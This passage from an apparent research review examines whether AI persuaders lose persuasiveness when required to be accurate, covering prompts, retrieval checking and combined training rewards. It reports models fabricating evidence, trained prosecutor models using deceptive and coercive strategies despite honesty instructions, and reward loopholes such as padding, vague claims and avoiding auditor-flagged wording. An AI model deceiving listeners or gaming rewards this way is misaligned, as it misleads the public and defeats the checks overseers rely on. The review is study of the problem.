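These differences probably don't explain the result. Age wasn't reliably associated with how far people moved, and a less persuadable sample should have moved less in both directions, not mainly in one. Studies 1 and 2 also used separate samples, and their results were similar. The researchers didn't register Study 3 in advance, but they decided on the new prompt before collecting any data and repeated the analysis they had registered for Study 2.

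A larger problem is that the new prompt both dropped the permission to invent evidence and added an instruction to use only true claims. Dropping the permission alone might have removed many of the false claims. This matters for interpreting other experiments because most persuasion prompts neither permit invented evidence nor require true claims.

### Asking for facts

Some prompts sound like accuracy instructions but don't require accuracy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models campaign for candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, and told them to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based". In their commentary on the study, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) wrote that the models made inaccurate claims "even under explicit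 instructions to remain truthful". This overstates what the prompt required. According to the published review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues first wrote that they told the models to be accurate, but changed this to "fact-based" during peer review because it was more precise. They did forbid false statements in one prompt, for a control conversation in which the model argued that cats are better than dogs.

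Participants rated their preference between two candidates from 0 to 100. Each effect in the table is the difference in final ratings between people whose model supported one candidate and people whose model supported the other, so it is roughly twice the effect of a single conversation. A search model rated the accuracy of each message from 0 to 100, and the accuracy averages below come from the study's regression results.

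| Election | Participants | Effect, fact-based prompt (points) | Effect, facts forbidden (points) | Accuracy, left-leaning candidate | Accuracy, right-leaning candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | not tested | about 90 | about 67 |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 | 82 | 80 |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 | 82 | 75 |

Models supporting the right-leaning candidate were less accurate in all three countries but no more persuasive. The American gap also appeared when the researchers had 12 other models write opening replies. To check the accuracy ratings for political bias, they asked about 800 Democrats and Republicans to judge a sample of 80 ratings, and on average the group agreed with each one. However, some claims were rated low because they were selective, not because they were false. For example, the search model marked down an argument that Donald Trump's tax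 reforms had produced economic growth, because much of that growth continued a trend from before he took office.

The American conversations are also some evidence against the idea that models become less accurate because they run out of good claims. If they had been running out, accuracy should have fallen as the conversations went on. Instead, average accuracy rose, mainly because the pro-Trump messages improved, and the gap between the two sides shrank from about 35 points in the opening message to about 9 in the last. But the conversations were short, and the ratings cover whole messages, so they can't show what happens to individual claims in a long list.

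For some participants in the Polish experiment, the researchers removed all the advice on how to persuade from the prompt, including the word "fact-based", and just told the model to win support for its candidate. Accuracy fell by about 1 point, and the persuasive effect changed by −1.8 points (95% interval −6.3 to 2.7). Asking for fact-based arguments therefore seems to have had little effect on accuracy, probably because the models would have used facts anyway.

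### Forbidding facts

A model can avoid making false claims by making no factual claims at all. Lin and colleagues tried this in Canada and Poland by telling some models not to use facts or evidence. These models relied on comparisons instead. One likened Mark Carney, the Liberal candidate in Canada, to a ship's captain in turbulent waters and then to a skilled gardener.

Forbidding models from using facts reduced their persuasive effect by 59% in Canada and 78% in Poland. In Poland, supporters of the right-leaning candidate, Karol Nawrocki, moved towards his opponent after a model argued for Nawrocki without facts. The messages' average accuracy score fell by about 5 points in Canada and did not detectably change in Poland. A message without statistics can still include a doubtful claim, such as that a candidate has "a proven track record".

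The researchers also told these models not to use "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking" or arguments based on reasons. One of the study's referees called this prompt "extremely lobotomizing". Some of the lost persuasion may therefore come from poor reasoning rather than missing facts. Still, the results suggest that a model would lose much of its persuasiveness if it responded to an accuracy instruction by avoiding facts altogether. In Study 3, GPT-4o made about as many factual claims as before, and more of them were true.

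The information prompt that Hackenburg and colleagues used in the UK asked for a lot of evidence without requiring it to be true, so a model could follow it by inventing studies. If the prompt also required accuracy, inventing studies would violate it. The UK results therefore don't show how much persuasion would remain with that requirement.

### Questions where neither side is false

Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject for persuasion because the truth is usually clear. Most political arguments are about what a government should do, and both sides can find true claims to support their position. An accuracy instruction might reduce persuasiveness much less in these arguments, but published experiments that test this by comparing the same persuader with and without the instruction are hard to find.

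The closest example is *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. The researchers told it to argue for the consensus view among academic economists without fabricating evidence or using deception. But they prohibited fabrication and deception in every conversation, so their results can't show how much less persuasive this made ChatGPT, if at all. ChatGPT was also arguing for the expert consensus, where claims that are both true and persuasive should be easiest to find.

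Lin and colleagues provide indirect evidence from an experiment on a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. They told models to persuade people to vote yes or no, without requiring the claims to be true, and gave a control group the conversation about cats and dogs. The median accuracy score was 90 out of 100, and the two sides differed by about 1 point, which could be due to chance. Among the 193 people without extreme views on the issue, those who talked with the model arguing for "yes" finished 23 points more supportive of the measure than those who talked with the model arguing for "no".

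So models can be persuasive on both sides of a policy question while making mostly accurate claims. There were few inaccurate claims in these conversations for an accuracy instruction to prevent, so it would probably have made the models only slightly less persuasive. The loss could be larger when a model has to make many more claims. These models kept their replies under about 200 words, whereas models using the information prompt can make dozens of claims in a conversation.

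A simple experiment could directly test whether an accuracy instruction makes a model less persuasive. Researchers would give the model the information prompt, add the accuracy instruction for a random half of participants, and have the model argue for both sides of each policy. If opinions varied as much as they did in the UK fabrication test, the study would need about 7,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point loss in persuasion.

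### How the cost depends on the conclusion

These results suggest that there is no single cost of accuracy. It depends on the conclusion the model has to defend. Let $F_c(a)$ be the earlier $F(a)$, the largest persuasive effect available at accuracy $a$ or above, for a particular conclusion $c$. The cost of requiring that level of accuracy is then

$$C_c(a) = F_c(0) - F_c(a)$$

$C_c(a)$ is probably small when the conclusion is true, because enough good evidence usually exists, but it can be large when the conclusion is false, because the most convincing evidence has to be invented. Costello and colleagues didn't measure $C_c(a)$, since they tested one instruction on one model. A more skilful truthful persuader might make a better case for a conspiracy theory than GPT-4o did, in which case $C_c(a)$ would be smaller than their figures suggest.

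Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern with questions on science, logic and probability. Advisers made more false and misleading statements when they argued for a wrong answer. When they argued for the correct one, they used more mathematics and appealed more often to general principles. People defending something true can often explain why it is true, which someone defending a mistake can't do.

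An experiment's choice of topics can therefore determine how much persuasiveness a model appears to lose when it is told to use only true claims. Researchers might conclude that the tradeoff barely exists if they tested only corrections of conspiracy theories, or that it is severe if they tested only the promotion of such theories. An average across both would mostly reflect how many topics of each kind they included.

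When a model becomes less persuasive in arguing for false conclusions, everyone benefits except the people promoting them. Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at correcting them. With the instruction, it moved people 6.4 points further when arguing against a theory than when arguing for one.

If a model makes more false claims for one candidate in an election, telling it to make only true claims will change more of what it says for that candidate, and the company that gives the instruction may be accused of bias. The instruction needn't make the model less persuasive for that candidate, since the less accurate side in the election experiments gained no visible advantage from its inaccuracy.

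An accuracy instruction is a weak safeguard against deliberate misuse, because a person who wants to spread a conspiracy theory can leave it out. Costello and colleagues present their instruction as a proof of concept, although they found that one newer model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories even with permission to lie. Further training can also weaken an instruction, as it did with the Old Bailey prosecutors, who fabricated more and more evidence despite instructions to be honest.

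## Looking up sources before making claims

In retrieval grounding, a model looks up sources and bases its claims on them instead of on memory alone. This can catch errors, such as a misremembered study, that telling the model to be truthful can't.

### From objection to checked claim

Suppose a chatbot is arguing for a 20 mph speed limit in towns, and the listener replies that such limits don't prevent injuries. A system with a full checking loop would do the following:

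1. Turn the objection into a search query, such as "20 mph limit casualties before and after".
2. Fetch several documents and pick out the relevant passages.
3. Draft a reply that ties each factual claim to a passage.
4. Split the draft into single claims and compare each one with its passage, and perhaps with the results of a new search.
5. Keep the claims that pass, correct or soften those with partial support, and drop the rest.

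A simpler system stops after the draft, without checking whether the model read the passages correctly. The table shows which errors the full loop can remove.

| Error | Can the loop remove it? |
|---|---|
| Misremembered figure | Usually, if a passage contains the right one |
| Invented study | Usually, because a search won't find it, although a similar real study may confuse the checker |
| Outdated fact | Only if the search returns something more recent |
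| Passage that doesn't support the claim | Only if the checker reads the passage correctly |
| False or unreliable source | Only if the checker also consults better ones |
| One-sided selection | No, because every claim can pass |

One-sided selection of evidence can begin with the search query. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a system for writing arguments that generates separate web searches for each subtopic, based on what that part of the argument is meant to achieve. A search for evidence that lower limits prevent injuries will tend to find some, and checking the resulting claims won't reveal the studies that found no effect.

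When a model is unsure, leaving out individual claims works much better than withholding the whole answer. Luo and colleagues scored long answers on the share of claims that search results supported and on whether the answer contained enough supported claims to be useful. Qwen3-8B averaged 65.6 out of 100 on five tests. Training it to keep only the reliable parts of its reasoning raised its average to 69.1. Training it to abstain when unsure lowered the average to 30.2, and a model that abstains also makes no persuasive argument.

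### A prediction about volume

If models become less accurate because they run out of facts they know well, retrieval should give them more true claims to use, so they can follow the information prompt with a much smaller loss of accuracy. Retrieval should help less on topics where there are few true claims to find.

Checking alone would not have this effect, because it only removes claims. Let $a$ be the share of drafted claims that are accurate, $s$ the probability that the checker passes an accurate claim, and $u$ the probability that it passes an inaccurate one. The accuracy of what remains is

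$$A' = \frac{sa}{sa + u(1-a)}$$

The March 2025 GPT-4o made about 17 accurate and 10 inaccurate claims per conversation when given the information prompt. A checker that passed 90% of the accurate claims and 20% of the inaccurate ones would leave about 17 claims, 88% of them accurate. If true and false claims persuade equally well, cutting the number of claims from about 27 to 17 would reduce persuasion by about 1.7 points, based on the earlier estimate of 2.6 points per doubling. That is nearly half of the 3.6 points that this model gained from the prompt.

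To get back to 27 claims, the system would have to draft about 42 and discard 15. This works only if the extra drafts are as accurate as the earlier ones, and retrieval might keep them accurate.

A developer could already run the kind of automated check that Hackenburg and colleagues used in 2025 on each reply before the listener sees it. Researchers would then need a different checker to measure accuracy, because the first one would rate the claims it had let through as accurate, even those that were false.

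### Tests of grounded persuaders

No published randomised experiment on human political persuasion appears to compare the same model with and without retrieval and measure both belief change and claim accuracy, though several studies come close.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested chatbots on events too recent to be in their training data. The first experiment took place within two weeks of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and the second about a week after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The researchers compiled confirmed facts from news reports and put them in the prompt. In the Trump experiment, they also listed open questions and rumours that investigators had debunked. In the Kirk experiment, the model could also search the web, but only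 to verify facts.

People who suspected a conspiracy were randomly assigned to talk with a chatbot about it, read a list of about 15 facts with citations, or chat about cats and dogs.

| | Trump experiment | Kirk experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who suspected a conspiracy | 472 | 1,042 |
| Fall in belief, chatbot compared with cats and dogs (points) | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Fall in belief, chatbot compared with fact list (points) | 5.6 | 6.5 |

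A chatbot that relied on supplied facts was persuasive. But every chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory received the facts, so the experiments can't show whether the facts made the chatbots more or less persuasive. The researchers also didn't score the accuracy of these chatbots' claims.

The Trump experiment also suggests that a truthful persuader can sometimes manage with few facts. Almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, and the chatbot used evidence and reasoning less often than in earlier conversations about long-established conspiracy theories. It more often pointed out how much was still unknown and encouraged people to rely on credible sources. This approach suits someone arguing against a conspiracy theory, because a lack of evidence helps their case, but it would probably be less useful to someone arguing for a new tax.

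The model did not always use the facts it was given. In 37 of the roughly 1,000 conversations about Kirk, the chatbot told people that he had not been killed, although the prompt described his death in detail. The model's training data ended before the assassination, so it probably treated the news as another false rumour. The Old Bailey prosecutors also had the relevant evidence, but made up more evidence anyway.

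#### Retrieval in political debates

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without retrieval on British politics. Three models and 13 students debated government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Crowdworkers then read pairs of excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker. Each model took part in three versions, and the table compares the two that differed only in retrieval. Scores run from 0 for the weakest of the 22 debaters to 1 for the strongest.

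| Model | Judged persuasiveness, without → with retrieval | Debate results, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 → 1.00 | 0.69 → 0.62 |
| Grok-3 | 0.92 → 0.99 | 0.77 → 0.57 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.77 → 0.85 | 0.70 → 0.75 |

Readers found all three models more persuasive with retrieval. The debate results are harder to interpret, because a debater lost by conceding or withdrawing its original claim, and each model judged for itself whether it had done so. The scores may partly reflect how readily a model conceded. Robinson and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and give no margins of error.

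These models also retrieved arguments rather than evidence. The database scored each argument on a left-to-right scale, and a debater could retrieve only arguments from its own side. The researchers didn't check whether the resulting claims were true. Judging a transcript to be persuasive is also different from changing one's mind.

In another experiment, *DiPS* (2026), people played residents deciding whether to evacuate and talked with three chatbots in random order. One chatbot retrieved examples, and another was a plain prompted model. The retrieval chatbot did better with characters who resembled those in the training conversations, but the plain model did much better with new characters. Examples that worked on one person may not work on another, so this result is weak evidence about retrieving facts.

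#### Advertising

Marketing studies provide some evidence that persuasive text can also be accurate. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Realtor*, built a system that writes property listings by matching a home's features to a buyer's preferences. Potential buyers clearly preferred its descriptions to those written by human experts, and its descriptions were just as accurate. *Generating Attractive and Authentic Copywriting from Customer Reviews* reports that a system that based its advertisements on reviews wrote text that was more attractive and more faithful to the source than text from GPT-3.5, which is now an old model.

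These results show that grounded text can appeal to people without losing accuracy, at least when the writer has a reliable description of the product. They are weaker evidence that grounding caused the appeal, since the systems differed from their competitors in other ways. A house also has a fairly short list of relevant facts, which the seller usually knows, whereas someone arguing about a disputed policy has to find the evidence and decide which sources to trust.

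### Poor sources and misread ones

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) shows how much results can differ between systems that all search the web. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, took 15 recent false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the questions to four search engines, three of which showed AI summaries above their results, and to six chatbots with web access.

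Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They completely failed to challenge the story in 12 of 180 answers (7%). Ordinary search results failed in 18 of 120 cases (15%), where the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The search engines' AI summaries failed more often than either, but debunked most of the stories. Google's summaries did well, while Microsoft Bing's usually failed to debunk the stories.

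The chatbots and the summaries both had web access, so that can't explain the gap between them. The gap may come from how many pages a system reads, how it weighs them, or whether it checks the question's premise. Some of it may also come from which questions got summaries, since Bing showed one for fewer than half of them.

A citation can make a falsehood more convincing. For example, Meta AI attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point. The magazine had never published the story, which came from a video impersonating it. Meta AI said it couldn't find official confirmation, but not until the sixth paragraph of its answer.

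Real sources can also fail to support the claims next to them. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited pages did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries. Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation and only a small fraction were fabricated, so the rate of false claims was probably much lower. If one in nine claims were unsupported, a persuader making 27 claims would make three that its sources did not support.

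The supply of good sources matters too. Abu-Fadel reports that in a study by Morgan Wack and others, models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had covered and 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had covered. A persuasive model that looks up sources may therefore have more trouble staying accurate on local policy disputes, which fact-checkers rarely cover, than on famous conspiracy theories. Fact-checks can also enter a model's training data, so retrieval may not explain the whole difference.

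Search may also encourage developers to let models answer questions the models used to decline. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes an earlier NewsGuard audit of chatbots that had gained web search and stopped refusing questions about the news. Search improved some answers, but NewsGuard found that the chatbots had become more likely to repeat falsehoods about breaking news.

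No model in these tests had to persuade anyone. Persuasion adds a reason to accept a bad source, because the strongest support a search returns for the model's side may be a false story.

### Cost, delay and visible links

Checking 42 drafted claims in a seven-turn conversation means six checks per reply, and each may need its own search. This costs money and makes the listener wait. The wait could reduce persuasion. In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, AI models limited to human length and speed were about 4 points less persuasive, but nobody knows how much of that loss came from the slower replies.

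A campaign knows which issues it will discuss, so it could avoid most of the delay by checking its facts in advance. Costello, Rabb and colleagues did something similar with prepared facts. A prepared list is less useful when a listener raises an unexpected objection, so a practical system might search only then. Training can also save time. Luo and colleagues used search during training to label reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and the trained models answered up to 37% faster, partly because they left out doubtful material.

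It is also unclear whether visible links would make a grounded persuader more convincing. In the conspiracy experiments, the fact list with citations lowered belief by only about 1 point more than a chat about cats and dogs, so citations do not persuade much by themselves. But the list lacked any reply to the reader's own reasons, and the researchers didn't test it without citations. Links might increase trust in a chatbot's claims or help people catch its mistakes. The effect on trust could be the larger of the two if few people open the links.

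### The missing experiment

In a direct test, researchers would give one model the information prompt and randomly assign each participant to one of three versions. The model would rely on memory in the first version, search before replying in the second, and search and then check every claim in the third. It would argue for both sides of each policy, and some of the policies would be obscure. The researchers would ask for the same number of claims in every version and delay replies in the faster versions to match the slowest. They would also show links to a random half of the participants in the two search versions, and have human fact-checkers rate the claims.

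Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 3,750 people per version, as in the proposed test of the accuracy instruction. If the checked version were much more accurate and lost less than a point of persuasion, retrieval would have removed most of the tradeoff on those policies. If it lost several points while making just as many claims, either the true claims it found were less persuasive than the false ones they replaced, or checking made its tone too cautious. Comparing results for well-documented and obscure policies would show whether the supply of sources limits how much retrieval can help.

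## Training for persuasion and accuracy together

Developers can also build fact-checking into training by rewarding a model for accuracy as well as for changing beliefs. If this works, the model drafts fewer false claims, which leaves fewer to filter out later.

### Weights and minimum requirements

The simplest way to combine the two goals is a weighted sum. If $P$ is the persuasiveness of a reply and $A$ is its accuracy, the reward is

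$$R = P + wA$$

The weight $w$ sets how much persuasion the developer will give up for a unit of accuracy. Plotting the results for many weights traces the Pareto frontier, or at least the part the method can reach.

In the earlier example of choosing among 12 drafts, the drafts were 80% accurate on average, and accuracy had a correlation of −0.1 with the predicted persuasion score. Suppose the developer measures predicted persuasion ($P$) and accuracy ($A$) in standard deviations and picks the draft with the highest $P + wA$. If both follow bell curves, the expected results are as follows.

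| Weight on accuracy | Persuasion gain kept | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 77.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 80.0% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 83.6% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 89.1% |
| 1 | 67% | 96.4% |

A weight of 0.1 restores all the lost accuracy and gives up only half a percent of the persuasion gain. Further improvements in accuracy sacrifice more persuasion. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 1 adds 7 percentage points of accuracy but loses more than a fifth of the persuasion gain. The numbers are invented, but the pattern should be common, because there are usually other drafts almost as persuasive as the best one, and some of them will be more accurate.

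The other way to combine the goals is to set a minimum accuracy $a$ and look for the most persuasive system that meets it. This rules out any system with accuracy below $a$, however persuasive it is, whereas a weighted sum can still reward a false claim if it is persuasive enough.

A developer who sets a minimum accuracy may also choose a system that no weight would select. Suppose a system E, with an effect of 8.4 points and 70% accuracy, is added to systems C (9 points, 62% accurate) and D (8 points, 88% accurate) from the earlier table. E is on the frontier because neither C nor D beats it on both measures. But E scores higher than C only if a percentage point of accuracy is worth more than 0.075 points of persuasion, and higher than D only if it is worth less than 0.022, so no weight ranks E first. A developer who required at least 70% accuracy would choose E.

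A requirement gives no credit for progress, so if every early attempt falls short, they all fail equally and the model has nothing to learn from.

### Penalising the prosecutor

Wei and colleagues define their goal as a requirement but trained their Old Bailey prosecutors with a weighted sum:

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f - 0.3\sum_{k=1}^{11} x_k$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the juror's initial probability of guilt, $\mu_3$ is the probability after the third round, and $r_f$ is a small bonus for correct formatting. Each $x_k$ is 1 if an auditing model finds the $k$-th type of misaligned strategy anywhere in the prosecutor's arguments, and 0 otherwise. Four of the 11 types are distortive, such as false information and misrepresentation, and seven are coercive, such as threats and telling the juror what to conclude. The stubborn juror starts at 0.1, so the largest possible belief shift is 0.9, and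 using three types of misaligned strategy would cancel it out.

The researchers trained each model for 200 steps from three starting points, always with a prompt that listed the permitted and forbidden strategies. One starting point was the ordinary model. The other two were versions that had first learned from 614 examples without any misconduct. The model itself wrote the examples for one version, and GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, wrote them for the other. The table shows the results for the ordinary models and for those that learned from GPT-5.4-mini's examples.

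| Starting point | Model | Fall in misaligned strategies per trial | Increase in belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | Qwen3-4B | 56.7% | 27.3% |
| Ordinary model | Qwen3-8B | 55.3% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini's examples | Qwen3-4B | 72.1% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini's examples | Qwen3-8B | 60.5% | 48.5% |

All four models became more persuasive and behaved better. The two that learned from GPT-5.4-mini balanced persuasion and good behavior about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Models that learned from their own clean examples did about the same as the ordinary ones. The benefit therefore probably came from GPT-5.4-mini's skill at arguing honestly, not just from the lack of misconduct in its examples.

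Persuasion improved much less with penalties than without them. Training on belief shift alone had brought both models to a shift of 0.86. If the percentages in the table are relative to roughly the same starting figures, the penalised ordinary models reached only about 0.62 and 0.47, gaining about a third and a fifth as much, respectively, with twice as many training steps.

Most of the fall in misconduct came from a drop in coercive strategies, and distortive ones were harder to reduce. Only distortion affects the accuracy of claims, so accuracy probably improved less than the totals suggest. Perhaps coercion is easier to unlearn because it can be recognized from the wording, whereas avoiding distortion requires checking each statement against the evidence.

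The same Qwen model played the juror, set the penalties and scored the results, so the prosecutors could have learned to avoid wording that it classified as misconduct. Two checks reduce this concern. The PhD students, who largely agreed with Qwen's verdicts, had reviewed some penalised models, though seeing the verdicts may have influenced them. The pattern was also similar when DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the juror.

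### Fixes that didn't last or didn't help

Before any training, a prompt listing the forbidden strategies reduced misconduct by 6.2% for Qwen3-4B and 13.8% for Qwen3-8B. When Wei and colleagues then trained the models on belief shift alone, this improvement soon wore off. The models sometimes correctly identified the forbidden strategies in their written reasoning but still used them in their arguments. The effect of learning from GPT-5.4-mini's examples lasted longer, but misconduct still rose during training.

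Since some of the fabrications seemed to be hallucinations, the researchers also trained the models to distinguish real evidence from false. The training examples included real evidence, paraphrases of it, copies with one detail changed, and the models' own fabrications. The models became nearly perfect at recognising new fabrications, but used almost as many misaligned strategies as before. The test contained only fabrications, so a model that had become more inclined to answer "false" would also have done well, although the true examples in training should have limited this.

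Penalties had the opposite effect, reducing misconduct without making the models much better at recognising fabrications. A model that can recognise a false claim still has no incentive to omit it if the claim raises its reward.

### Why a second fabrication costs nothing

The penalty depends only on whether the prosecutor used a type of misconduct, so it is the same for six fabricated claims as for one. Suppose each fabricated claim raises the juror's probability of guilt by 0.08. The table shows how fabrication changes the reward under this penalty and under a hypothetical penalty of 0.1 per fabricated claim.

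| Fabricated claims | Gain in belief | Net reward, 0.3 per type | Net reward, 0.1 per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.24 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 0.32 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| 6 | 0.48 | +0.18 | −0.12 |

With a penalty per type, one fabrication lowers the reward but six raise it, and cutting back from six to three would lower the prosecutor's reward. A penalty per claim makes every additional fabrication lower the reward.

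This is an inference from the formula, and Wei and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of penalty. It may partly explain why distortion was harder to reduce. A penalty for each fabricated claim would be easy to add, because the auditing model already lists these claims before the researchers convert the list into a yes or no. But the penalty would have to exceed the reward gained from the most persuasive fabrication, and a model might reduce its penalty by packing several inventions into one claim.

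### Fact-checking rewards and their loopholes

Researchers who train models to write long factual answers have tried several ways of rewarding accuracy. The obvious reward is the share of claims that are accurate, but a model can score 100% by making a single safe claim.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that models trained for accuracy alone gave shorter and less detailed answers. Rewarding the number of correct facts as well created a different problem. When they asked an early model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration lawyer and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Their final reward therefore has three parts:

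$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

$T$ is the number of claims and $F$ is the number that a search supports. $B$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ control how much detail and quality matter. On six tests, the share of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and answers contained 23% more supported claims without becoming less helpful.

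Liu and Wang's reward gives 1 for each true claim and subtracts 0.6 for every claim, true or false. An answer that is off-topic or impossible to verify gets −1 overall, however many true claims it contains. Liu and Wang also varied the penalty per claim, and each value produced a different frontier between accuracy and the share of important facts that the answer covered. A penalty of 0.6 worked best. With a penalty of 1, a true claim scores 0 and a false one scores −1, so a model can't score higher than it would by making no claims, and models trained this way became too cautious.

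*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used an all-or-nothing reward. An answer gets 0 if a checker finds any contradiction with the retrieved documents, and 1 otherwise. Training Qwen3-8B with this reward reduced the average number of claims in its biographies from 30.0 to 13.6. Almost all the lost claims were wrong, since the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

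The researchers also rewarded a model for the share of its claims that sources supported. Its answers became vaguer and more obvious, and its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 under the all-or-nothing reward. But the all-or-nothing reward had a loophole too, since answers became very short when the researchers weakened a separate penalty for drifting away from the original model.

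These rewards also don't work equally well on every model. Luo and colleagues tested both, using a score based on accuracy and the number of correct claims. Both rewards raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by more than 6 points, but neither changed the score of Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B by as much as a point.

Suppose a developer used these rewards to train a chatbot that argues for free school breakfasts. The table gives a loophole for each.

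| Reward | Loophole | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are accurate | Make one safe claim | "Some schools serve breakfast." |
| Credit per true claim, minus a fixed cost | Add obvious truths | "Children go to school in the morning." |
| All-or-nothing check for contradictions | Say little, or say things nobody can contradict | "Many teachers quietly support this." |

The all-or-nothing reward seems particularly risky for persuasion. A check for contradictions may pass an invented study, because no document mentions it. A persuader that makes many claims is also less likely to earn the reward. If each claim has a 95% chance of being accurate, a reply with four claims has no errors 81% of the time, but a conversation with 27 claims has none only 25% of the time.

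Adding belief change to the reward should close some of these loopholes, since silence and platitudes rarely persuade anyone. Padding could still raise the reward if people take a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case. A combined reward would also allow true but misleading claims, because they can score well on both accuracy and persuasion.

### Combined rewards in sales

Companies already use combined rewards to train persuasive models. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, trained a model for Fliggy, Alibaba's travel business, to persuade hotel managers to lower their prices. The main reward, $M$, came from a model that predicts which replies human experts would prefer. A second model judged style and whether the reply followed company procedure, and simple rules checked prices and banned terms. The researchers combined these checks into a score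 $E$ between −100 and 100 and used it to scale the main reward. When $M$ is positive, the total is

$$R = M\left(1 + \frac{E}{100}\right)$$

A reply with $M = 2$ and $E = -50$ therefore gets 1. Even the worst score on the checks can only reduce a positive reward to zero, so a smooth reply that quotes the wrong price never scores below zero. When $M$ is negative, the plus sign becomes a minus, so failing the checks makes the penalty larger.

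Fliggy tested the model in 9,653 real conversations. The model reached agreement on 25.3% of price requests, compared with 19.3% for the company's existing system, which was built around recognising the customer's intent. Tests on real people are rare, but this one compared a new language model with an older kind of system, so it can't show how much the combined reward contributed. The researchers prohibited false promises and invented facts, but didn't separately report how accurate the model's claims were.

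A reward that combines several goals doesn't always include accuracy. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for the listener's final decision, for using good strategy, and for changes in the listener's attitude after each turn. The model won full agreement from simulated listeners in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best version without the turn-by-turn reward. None of the three parts measures whether the model's claims are true, so this reward could encourage fabrication just as a reward based only on the outcome could.

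### Training a seller not to deceive

Abdulhai and colleagues penalized a model playing a house seller for belief misalignment, their measure of how far a listener's beliefs end up from the truth. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in several ways to persuade a buyer to visit. The table compares some of the results with those of the model's standard chat version.

| Training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
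|---|---|---|
| Standard chat version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, task reward and low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO, a method for training a model on feedback about its outputs, reduced misalignment by 77.6%, but the task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. The researchers describe the reduction in misalignment as coming "without significant sacrifice to task performance".

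The model trained only to succeed at the task also scored 0.40, so the sellers may have become less effective because of something else about the training, such as the method or its settings, rather than honesty. Adding the misalignment penalty to the KTO reward reduced misalignment by a third and left task success about the same. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations did even better on the task, and it halved misalignment with almost no loss of task success.

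Prompting was less reliable here too. A larger Llama model had a misalignment score of 0.75 when the researchers told it to be honest, compared with 0.67 without that instruction.

The misalignment score also has a loophole, because a seller who says nothing about the house leaves the buyer's beliefs unchanged. Some of PPO's improvement could therefore come from the seller saying less. Counting the true features each seller mentioned would help test this.

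### The shape of the frontier

The models in both experiments started well short of the best achievable combinations of persuasion and good conduct. The Old Bailey prosecutors became more persuasive while using fewer than half as many misaligned strategies, and the house sellers became much less misleading while losing almost no persuasiveness. For models like these, a tradeoff between persuasion and good conduct mostly means that nobody has trained them for both. The same may be true with human listeners, since the fine-tuning that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025 also raised accuracy without making models less persuasive.

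Some tradeoff seems to remain near the edge of the frontier. No penalised prosecutor came close to the unpenalised ones' belief shift of 0.86, and the least misleading seller was also among the least successful. But Wei and colleagues tried only one penalty weight besides zero, so it is unclear whether persuasion falls gradually or suddenly as the penalty increases. Wei and colleagues suggest that the prosecutors did not explore enough honest strategies, and the better results after learning from GPT-5.4-mini support this. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to a lack of skill, which further training could reduce.

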